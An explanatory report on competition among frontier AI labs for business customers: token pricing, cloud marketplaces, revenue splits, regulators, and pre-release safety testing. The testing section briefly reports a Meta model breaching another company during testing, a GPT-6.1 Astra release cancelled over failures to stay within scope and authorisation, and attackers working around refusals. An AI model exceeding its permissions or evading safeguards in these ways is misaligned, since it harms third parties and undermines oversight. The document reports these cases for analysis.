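# Competition among frontier AI labs for business customers, falling prices, and safety testing before release

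## How do AI labs sell to businesses, and what do they test before a release?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. These labs compete to sell other businesses access to their models, and in 2026 they cut their prices steeply. Before releasing a model, they also test it for dangerous capabilities, ways people could misuse it, and unintended behaviour. This safety testing takes staff, computers and weeks that a lab could otherwise put into selling. People who follow the industry disagree about whether competition for customers weakens the testing or helps sustain it.

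### The companies and their models

The three leading labs all released their current top models within nine days in November 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The next day Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available to everyone, addressing the release to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for complex professional work and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). A day later Google added Gemini 4 Neon, a lower-cost model for coding and analysis that it still described as frontier-level (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). A lead in this market can be short. Carbon entered Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability in first place, but Fable 5.2 was ahead of it less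 than two weeks after Google announced Carbon (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

Two other American companies sell their own models. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI makes Grok, whose version 4.7 was on sale in November. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company had just bought the coding startup Cursor when it pitched an earlier version, Grok 4.5, mainly as a tool for coding and agent work. Meta did not charge companies for a model until July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, and it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September.

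Other labs release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a prominent example. Any company with the hardware can run such a model and sell access to it, so the maker does not control the price. Meta also offers an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Together AI, an outside host, sells access to it at the same rates Meta charges for its own Muse Spark.

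Estimates of how many businesses use or pay for AI vary by source, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. In a US Census Bureau survey for the period ending in early May, 19.8% of businesses had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks. Among US customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September. The Census figure is the better guide to the whole economy because Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses.

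### What a business buys

The basic unit of sale is the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. A customer's software sends text to the model through an interface called an API and receives text back, and the lab charges for both. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

Input tokens are what the customer sends, such as instructions, documents and questions. Output tokens are what the model writes, usually including the reasoning it produces before answering. They cost more because the model has to generate them one at a time, while it can process input in bulk. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software has to resend the whole conversation each time. If the lab has stored its earlier processing of that text, it can reuse the work and bill those tokens as cache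 reads, at a far lower price.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's top public model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens of cache reads. Cached text therefore costs a fortieth as much as new input. This matters for a coding agent, a program in which the model works through a programming task by itself, reading files, changing them and running the result. Suppose the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and then makes 100 requests, each adding 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output and reading everything earlier from the cache.

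| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 170,000 | $8.00 | $1.36 |
| Output | 50,000 | $40.00 | $2.00 |
| Cache reads | 11,880,000 | $0.20 | $2.38 |
| Total | 12,100,000 | | $5.74 |

Without the cache, the same job would cost about $98. (This calculation ignores any fee for writing text to the cache, which OpenAI, for one, charges.) In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the blogger Woolf (2026) puts cache reads at 96 to 99% of token expenditure in coding work. That fits the token count in this example, but cache reads make up about two-fifths of the bill. Their share of the bill rises in longer sessions, because doubling the number of requests nearly quadruples the amount of text the model rereads.

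All of these are list prices, the published rates. A customer cares more about the effective price, the cost of a unit of finished work after discounts, caching and differences in how many tokens each model uses. The two can differ greatly. In OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra has the same input and output rates as Fable 5.2, and its cache reads cost twice as much. Yet OpenAI reports, in figures that Riley relays, that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work at 5% of the cost. If the list prices are equal, most of the cost difference has to come from the number of tokens used. OpenAI picked the test, and the ratio might be quite different for a buyer's own work.

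Prices also depend on speed. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs up to two and a half times faster, and OpenAI takes 40% off token rates for eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours.

Many companies don't use the API directly but buy seats, paying a regular fee for each employee who uses the lab's own application. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Team and Enterprise plans as well as in plans for individuals. These plans usually have usage limits, so token use matters here too. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI argues that models that need fewer output tokens let customers do more within their limits. The labs also sell coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity.

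A business can also use a model through a cloud model platform, a cloud provider's service that offers models under the provider's own contract, billing and security. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5.2 this way. Google Cloud advertises more than 200 models on one platform, including rivals' models. Large customers often sign committed-spend contracts, agreeing to spend a set sum over a period in return for a discount. One example is the one-year savings plan in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

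### Training and inference

A lab pays to train a model before earning any revenue from it. Training costs include computing power, data, researchers and failed experiments. The lab also pays for inference, which is running the finished model, every time the model answers a request.

Write F for the cost of training, p for the price of a million tokens, c for the cost of serving them, and q for the number of millions sold. Then

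profit = (p − c) × q − F

and the lab breaks even when q = F ÷ (p − c). Some invented round numbers show how this behaves. If training costs $1 billion, the price is $4 and serving costs $2, the lab has to sell 500 trillion tokens to recover its money. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 50%. Now let it cut the price to $3. The gross margin falls to a third, and the break-even volume doubles to 1,000 trillion tokens. A price cut of a quarter has doubled the amount the lab needs to sell.

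This is why volume matters so much to labs. As long as the price stays above the cost of serving, every extra request helps recover costs the lab has already incurred and could not get back by refusing the business. Volume can also lower c, because the cost per request falls when chips serve many at once, and idle chips earn nothing. Engineering lowers it further. Woolf notes that Anthropic explained Claude Opus 5.5's lower price by saying the model "requires less compute to serve" than its predecessor.

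Labs have little time to earn back what they spend on a top model before their own next version replaces it as the best they sell. Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Successive versions probably share much of their training, though, so sales of each one need not cover the full cost of a new model.

Safety spending includes both fixed and variable costs. A lab pays for testing once per model, as it does for training, so testing adds less to the cost of each token as the lab sells more. Filters and monitoring run on live traffic, so their cost grows with use.

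### From a trained model to a release

The details differ between labs, and several of the steps below overlap or repeat, but the general sequence is much the same everywhere.

Testers usually start with what the model can do in areas where the ability itself is dangerous. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta's safety report for Muse Spark 1.1 covered chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control. OpenAI compares its results with thresholds set in advance in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and both GPT-6.2 models reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Experts have to design these tests, but running them is largely automatic and takes computing power. Even ten thousand runs of the coding job priced above would cost only about $57,000 at Anthropic's list price, and presumably less at Anthropic's own cost. But Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to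 work on a problem for days, and testing that ability also takes days. More chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run much shorter.

Misuse tests check whether a person with bad intentions could get harmful help from the model. Testers act as attackers and try to talk or trick their way past the model's refusals and filters. Software can generate many of the attacks, but judging whether an answer would really help someone make a pathogen requires a specialist, and there are few of them.

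Alignment tests look for harm that comes from the model itself rather than from a malicious user. Testers put the model in realistic situations and watch whether it deceives people, exceeds its permissions or interferes with oversight. OpenAI called off a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in internal tests of whether it stayed within its scope and authorisation, Riley reports. Alignment tests use a lot of computing power, and staff then have to read the records and interpret odd behaviour. The tests also need a secure environment. *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Meta model breached another company during testing after a contractor had given it internet access.

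Some labs also let outside groups, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute or the non-profit METR, test a model before release. How much these evaluators can learn depends heavily on the release schedule, because they need a near-final model and enough time to test it. A staged release is a looser form of outside testing. Google gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders nearly two weeks before the public got it, and OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) describes. Early access gives defenders a head start and shows the lab some real use, but the recipients are customers or partners who may not have been asked to look for faults.

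After testing, the lab builds and adjusts its safeguards, the measures that limit harm once the model is released. Fable 5.2 routes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor for abuse, and it lets security teams and life scientists apply for looser limits. Safeguards that are too strict drive away honest customers, and OpenAI accepts that GPT-6.2's safeguards restrict some legitimate research into software flaws. Adjusting safeguards takes staff, and someone should rerun the misuse tests after each change.

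The lab describes its tests and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model. Google calls its version a model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes as a structured overview of a model's design and evaluation. Writing one takes staff time when everyone is busiest.

Finally, the lab decides whether to release the model. It can simply release it or hold it back, but it usually adds safeguards first or restricts the strongest version to vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber.

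Competition puts pressure on the time, staff and computing power that labs have for testing. When a rival launches a model, a lab loses more by delaying its own, and three extra weeks of testing would equal almost a third of the ten weeks that Fable 5.1 spent as Anthropic's top public model. Frequent releases strain the staff, who may have to start testing one version before they have finished the last. Computing power used for tests cannot serve customers or train the next model, which matters most when a lab is short of chips. The price war helps here, because a model that needs less computing power to serve also needs less to test. A competitor's launch date therefore most affects the steps that more chips cannot speed up, such as outside evaluation, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and tests of tasks that last for days.

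## How do cloud platforms affect which models businesses use?

In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) takes both figures from Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes in the US before it first sells shares to the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the main marketplaces, and all three develop their own models. If a marketplace doesn't offer a lab's models, they are harder to buy for every company that runs its systems on that provider's cloud.

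### Why buy a model through a cloud provider?

An insurer that runs its systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) may want a model to read claims. If it buys from a lab it has never dealt with, procurement has to approve a new supplier, and lawyers have to negotiate a contract and terms for handling customers' data. The security team checks where the data goes and who could read it. Engineers connect the lab's service to the insurer's logins, network and records, and finance has one more bill to pay. These steps can take months in a large company, and they don't test how well the model reads claims.

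If Amazon Bedrock, the AWS model platform, offers the same model, the insurer has already done most of this work. When Bedrock added OpenAI's frontier models, Amazon (2026) said they came with the access rules, private network connections, encryption and activity logs that AWS customers already use. The insurer's staff can turn the model on with their existing accounts, and the cost appears on the AWS bill. Microsoft Foundry and Google's platform work similarly. Google Cloud says customers send requests to Google's own endpoints, the addresses their software calls, even when another lab made the model.

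Customers usually buy models through a cloud platform for reasons other than price. When GPT-5.6 arrived on Bedrock in July 2026, Amazon charged the same rates as OpenAI but let customers count the spending towards their existing AWS commitments, which can matter more than a discount. Suppose the insurer has promised to spend $10 million with AWS this year and is on track to spend $9 million. Under a typical contract, it would owe the missing $1 million anyway. If it buys $1 million of GPT-5.6 through Bedrock, its total spending stays at $10 million, whereas buying from OpenAI directly would raise the total to $11 million. A customer that has already passed its commitment doesn't have this reason to prefer Bedrock.

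A launch on a platform therefore helps a model most when customers already wanted it but found it awkward to buy. Before April 2026, the insurer could get Claude through Bedrock but not OpenAI's frontier models, so GPT had to be enough of an improvement to justify the paperwork. Once both were on Bedrock, the insurer could test them on a sample of claims and choose.

Cloud platforms also make it easier for businesses to switch between labs, which gives them another reason to stay with their cloud. AWS's *Models at a glance* advertises the ability to swap models "without rewriting code." That slightly overstates the ease, since a company still has to retest its instructions on the new model and check its mistakes, but changing models within AWS's Bedrock platform is far easier than changing clouds.

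Buying directly from a lab still has some advantages. A cloud platform may offer a model before it supports all of the related features. GPT-5.6 became generally available on Bedrock on 9 July, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support* (2026) announced wider API support and routing across regions only on 17 August. Some companies also want direct support from the lab's own engineers, or have no large cloud contract to use up.

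### Which models arrived where, and when?

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model to become available across the major cloud platforms. It launched on Amazon Bedrock in 2023, Google Cloud in 2024 and Microsoft Foundry in November 2025. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic, but neither had an exclusive right to sell its models.

Microsoft held the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models until 27 April 2026, when the two companies amended their agreement. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, but they still launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

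Amazon first offered OpenAI's frontier models the next day, so the two companies had clearly prepared beforehand. Directions on Microsoft (2026) traces the break back to the summer of 2025, when OpenAI agreed to use Google's cloud for some of its computing. In February 2026, OpenAI made AWS the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for building and managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Amazon therefore had exclusive rights to distribute one of OpenAI's agent products even after Microsoft lost its exclusivity over OpenAI's models.

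The main launches since then are below. Most of the OpenAI dates come from Amazon's running log. The 1 June date comes from announcements by both companies, quoted on the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026). The September date for Claude comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Launch |
|---|---|
| 28 April | OpenAI frontier models, Codex and an agent service in limited preview on Bedrock |
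| 1 June | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex generally available on Bedrock |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on Bedrock |
| 11 August | Two OpenAI cybersecurity offerings on Bedrock, for eligible customers |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 on Google Cloud |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 on all three clouds; Gemini 4 Neon on Google Cloud |

A preview lets selected customers experiment, but many companies will not run an important service on a preview. For those companies, OpenAI's frontier models became usable on Bedrock only in June. The delay has since mostly disappeared, and Amazon now gets new OpenAI models as part of the ordinary release.

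Google has put much of its effort into the software around the model. At its cloud conference in April, it launched the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which companies use to build agents, connect them to company systems and control what they may do. Hodge reports that it replaced Google's earlier platform, Vertex AI, and offers Claude alongside Google's own models. Google also set aside $750 million for partners that build and deploy agents, according to Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), and customers can get specialised agents from companies such as Adobe and Atlassian in the Gemini Enterprise app. In November, Google added Gemini 4 Neon, and Google Cloud lists five ways to pay for it: standard, priority and off-peak use, batches, and reserved capacity.

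Amazon sells two agent products. AgentCore works with any model, while Bedrock Managed Agents runs on OpenAI's agent harness, the program that gives a model its tools and keeps it working through a task. Amazon has tuned Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI's models, so a company that builds on it would probably find it harder to move its agents to Claude later. If agents become the main way businesses use AI, a company's choice of agent software could affect which models it uses more than the range of models its cloud platform offers.

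### How do labs and clouds split the money?

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, the platform collects the money and keeps a cut. Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September, and *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) relays its estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16% of sales through their platforms in 2025, or $351 million of $2.16 billion.

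Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a sales and marketing expense. Accountants call this gross booking. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that it makes Anthropic's revenue hard to compare with that of most public software companies. With net booking, Anthropic would report $84 in revenue and the same profit, but a lower gross margin. If serving the customer costs $50, the margin is 50% with gross booking and about 40% with net booking.

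OpenAI has told investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic answers that accounting rules require it because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service, making it the main party to the sale. Anthropic kept the method in its public filing (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). OpenAI's estimate is too high for 2025, when the fees were $351 million, but it fits 2026 better. Cloud sales were about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, and if the cloud platforms kept 16 cents of each dollar, their fees would have been about $1.25 billion. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the same period (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), so the fees would be about two-fifths of that total.

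Until April, Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products, and OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its own revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the end of Microsoft's payments as what Microsoft got in return for giving up exclusivity. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 at the same rate, which a source told CNBC is 20%, but the total is now capped.

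On these terms, OpenAI gets no direct share of a sale that Microsoft makes on Azure. It presumably gets most of the money from a sale on Amazon's Bedrock, although its terms with Amazon are not public. OpenAI may therefore prefer customers to buy from it directly or through Amazon, even though its products have to reach Azure first. Microsoft strongly prefers that they buy through Azure, because it keeps all the revenue from those sales, less the cost of serving the models.

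Cloud companies also collect some customer payments for a lab and hold the cash for a while. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it. Anthropic warned in the draft that a dispute or delay over those payments could hurt its cash flow, even where it had its own contract with the customer.

### What happens when a cloud is also an investor, a supplier and a rival?

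Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake at about $74 billion, based on a February valuation of Anthropic that has since more than doubled. After the share sale, Amazon should own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

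Much of the money goes back to the cloud providers as payment for computing. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic stated the minimum it must spend with each provider. The figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which also calculated the yearly averages.

| Cloud | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
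| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to put it right. The Microsoft contract is slightly looser, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Google's total was $114.5 billion in the first version of the filing and rose by almost $7 billion within a week, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, points out. (These are only part of Anthropic's spending commitments.)

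Anthropic's customers have promised to spend much less with it than it has promised to spend with cloud providers. In the first half of 2026, 80% of its revenue came from customers who pay only for what they use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses how easily those customers can leave. A fall in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic quickly and the cloud providers much later.

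Cloud companies that sell other labs' models may favour their own. Google would like customers to choose Gemini, and Amazon sells a family of models called Nova. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged possible conflicts of interest and said that the clouds can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote Claude. Companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus, so this is not evidence that a cloud has acted this way. But Anthropic also disclosed that the clouds have in the past been unwilling to supply all the computing power it asked for.

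Cloud providers have financial reasons not to favour their own models. When a customer picks Claude over Gemini on Google's platform, Google still takes a cut of the sale, earns money from the computing Anthropic buys, and owns part of Anthropic. It loses much less than it would if the customer went to another cloud, which probably explains why Google lists a rival's best model so promptly. This changes when chips are scarce, because Google must then choose between using them for Claude and using them for Gemini.

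Amazon and Google have little formal power over Anthropic's decisions. They hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a board whose majority comes from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. But funding gives them some influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a lab must hit a revenue target to get its funding, delaying a new model by a month could cost it that funding as well as a month of sales.

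### What did competition authorities find?

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at all three partnerships but did not open a full merger investigation into any of them. In September 2024 it concluded that it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together supplied less than a quarter of any relevant market. In November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the closest case. In March 2025 the authority found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control, a change that would have allowed a review. Its officials added that this finding did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

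These decisions were about whether merger law applied, so they do not settle whether the partnerships harm competition. One of the reasons, small turnover, would also be difficult to argue for a new deal today, since Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The US Federal Trade Commission examined the contracts in more detail, ordering the companies to hand over documents. In January 2025, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud providers had received shares in the labs or in their revenue, along with some consultation and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff identified three possible harms: other AI developers might struggle to get computing power and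 skilled people, labs might find it harder to switch cloud providers, and the providers might learn sensitive technical and business information that their rivals could not get. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now sell through several clouds, so a single partner has less power to shut either of them out than when the staff wrote. But leaving a cloud has become more expensive for Anthropic, because its minimum payments last until 2033 or 2036. Anthropic raised the same concern about information with investors nearly two years after the staff did.

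### Does a launch on a cloud platform change what customers use?

The best figures are Anthropic's. Sales through cloud platforms rose from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Total revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, so sales through clouds must have grown about eighteenfold and direct sales about ninefold. Customers clearly like buying this way, but many of them might have bought Claude directly otherwise, and it is impossible to tell from these shares how many.

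Microsoft Foundry began to offer Claude in November 2025, which opened a third large group of corporate customers. In the first half of 2026, cloud platforms' share of Claude sales was 48%, almost the same as before. The totals fit two explanations. Microsoft may have brought in plenty of new business while direct sales grew just as fast, or its customers may mostly have switched from one way of buying Claude to another.

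The only evidence of customer demand for OpenAI's models on Bedrock comes from company statements, and both companies had a commercial interest in promoting the launch. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports that the head of AWS described rapidly growing interest from customers just before the launch. SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026) quotes OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, calling access to the models "as easy as a click of a button". Amazon's announcement said that more than 4 million people used Codex each week, but they were already using it before it came to Bedrock. Neither company's launch announcements included a figure for how much customers used OpenAI's models on Bedrock.

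Investors expected some effect when Microsoft gave up exclusivity. Its shares fell about 3% that day, and those of Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, rose slightly. Bloomberg credits the exclusive right with helping Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom, which suggests that some companies chose a cloud in order to get a model. This would be the reverse of the insurer's situation, and it gives cloud providers a reason to offer every popular model, even when they sell a competing one.

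A proper test would compare companies that mainly used AWS with similar companies that mainly used Azure, to see whether spending on GPT rose faster in the first group after 1 June. Companies that manage business spending could probably run this test with their own data. Until somebody does, it seems reasonable to think that platform launches matter most when the customer would be content with either model, and for large companies with slow purchasing departments. Launches are unlikely to win customers for a model that does the work badly. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that clouds are also competing with discounts. This will make the effect of a launch harder to isolate.

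### Who tests a model that a cloud resells?

As far as the public terms show, the lab tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Neither the Microsoft–OpenAI terms nor Amazon's launch notices give the cloud provider any responsibility for this testing. A provider does have some opportunity to test a model before release. Google listed Fable 5.1 at about the time Anthropic released it, so Google's engineers must have started preparing earlier. But connecting a model to a billing system is different work from testing whether it would help someone make a pathogen, and a provider has no obvious commercial reason to repeat expensive tests the lab has already done.

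A lab can delay a model's release everywhere, as OpenAI did when it called off GPT-6.1 Astra, but a cloud can delay only its own listing. Google describes its partner models as a curated list, which implies that it can refuse one. Yet if Google held back a new Claude model because of concerns about its safety tests, customers could get the same model that day from Amazon, Microsoft or Anthropic. Google would lose sales and the public would be hardly any safer. An exclusive reseller has more influence because the lab has no other cloud to sell through. The end of exclusivity gave customers more choice, but it also meant that a single cloud does less for safety by holding a model back.

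Even an exclusive partner may release a model before its safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft gave a small number of Bing users in India results from an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not yet reviewed. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it to *The New York Times* in June 2024 and said the board had later approved the tests.

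Releasing a model through several clouds may also make a late delay more awkward for the lab. If three partners have prepared for a launch on the same day, a lab that finds a problem the week before and delays will disappoint all of them as well as its direct customers. It is hard to know from outside how much this affects labs' decisions.

Selling a model through a cloud platform can leave the lab with less information about how it is used after release, which makes abuse harder to monitor. Amazon tells customers that they can use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock without agreeing to share their data with OpenAI, and that Amazon's own operators have no access to the chips that run GPT-5.6. This privacy is a strong selling point for an insurer with confidential medical claims, but it also means OpenAI may not notice when somebody on Bedrock spends a month trying to get around a model's refusals. Automatic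 filters can still block a request without anyone reading it, but they are worse at detecting a pattern across many innocent-looking requests. The lab also learns less that it could use to test its next model.

The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity offerings, where misuse could do more damage. Amazon sells Daybreak Red, which gives access to a model trained for security work, and Daybreak Blue, which is GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defenders. It promises that nobody can access customers' prompts or outputs in either. Only eligible customers can use them, and they ask OpenAI or their AWS account team how to enrol. Because the two companies can see so little of what customers do afterwards, preventing misuse depends largely on how carefully they vet applicants.

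## How far have prices fallen, and why do labs cut them?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 through its API in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 in May 2024, and GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10 in August 2025. The input price of OpenAI's main model had fallen by 96% in under two and a half years, and GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4. Anthropic cut its prices later and all at once, from $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1 to $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* reported.

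A customer who needs only last year's quality has seen prices fall much faster than this, because a small new model can often do what a large old one did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured the effect in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). For each of several benchmark scores, it found the cheapest model that could reach that score at each date. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of hard science questions fell about 40-fold a year. Across all the scores Epoch AI examined, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls had begun only recently, and Epoch AI doubted that they would all last. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that a task on GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, cost about 6% of what it had cost a year earlier on a model of similar ability. That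 is a 17-fold fall, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

Prices for the main models then rose for a while. In December 2025, OpenAI charged $1.75 for input and $14 for output on GPT-5.2, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 that scores 54 on ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In April 2026 it launched GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30, which Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) describes as double the rate for GPT-5.4. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI quadrupled the input price of its main model and tripled the output price, and the steep cuts of 2026 started from that peak.

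### What have the labs charged since June 2026?

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column allows comparison by showing the cost of one coding session in which an agent reads 10 million tokens from the cache, takes in 0.2 million new input tokens and writes 0.1 million output tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
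| June | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | $17.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | $9.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 | 15.00 | 0.25 | $4.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | $1.80 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | $8.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, cut | 2.00 | 12.00 | 0.20 | $3.60 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | $0.36 |
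| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | $6.80 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | $9.50 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | $17.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | $3.40 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | $0.17 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | $4.80 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | $2.40 |
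| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.05 | $1.20 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 | $7.60 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 | $9.60 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | $2.40 |

For the first Sol model and its successor three months later, the sums are:

GPT-5.6 Sol: (10 × $0.50) + (0.2 × $5) + (0.1 × $30) = $5.00 + $1.00 + $3.00 = $9.00

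GPT-6.1 Sol: (10 × $0.10) + (0.2 × $2) + (0.1 × $10) = $1.00 + $0.40 + $1.00 = $2.40

That is a fall of 73%. These figures leave out the fee for writing text to the cache, which is 1.25 times the input rate, according to an OpenAI passage that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog. Including the fee would make the sessions cost $9.25 and $2.50, still a fall of 73%.

The same session would have cost about $3.50 on GPT-5.2 in December 2025, assuming OpenAI gave its usual 90% discount on cache reads. It costs 31% less on GPT-6.1 Sol, although that model's input price is higher. Customers have gained a lot since December, but more from better models than from lower rates.

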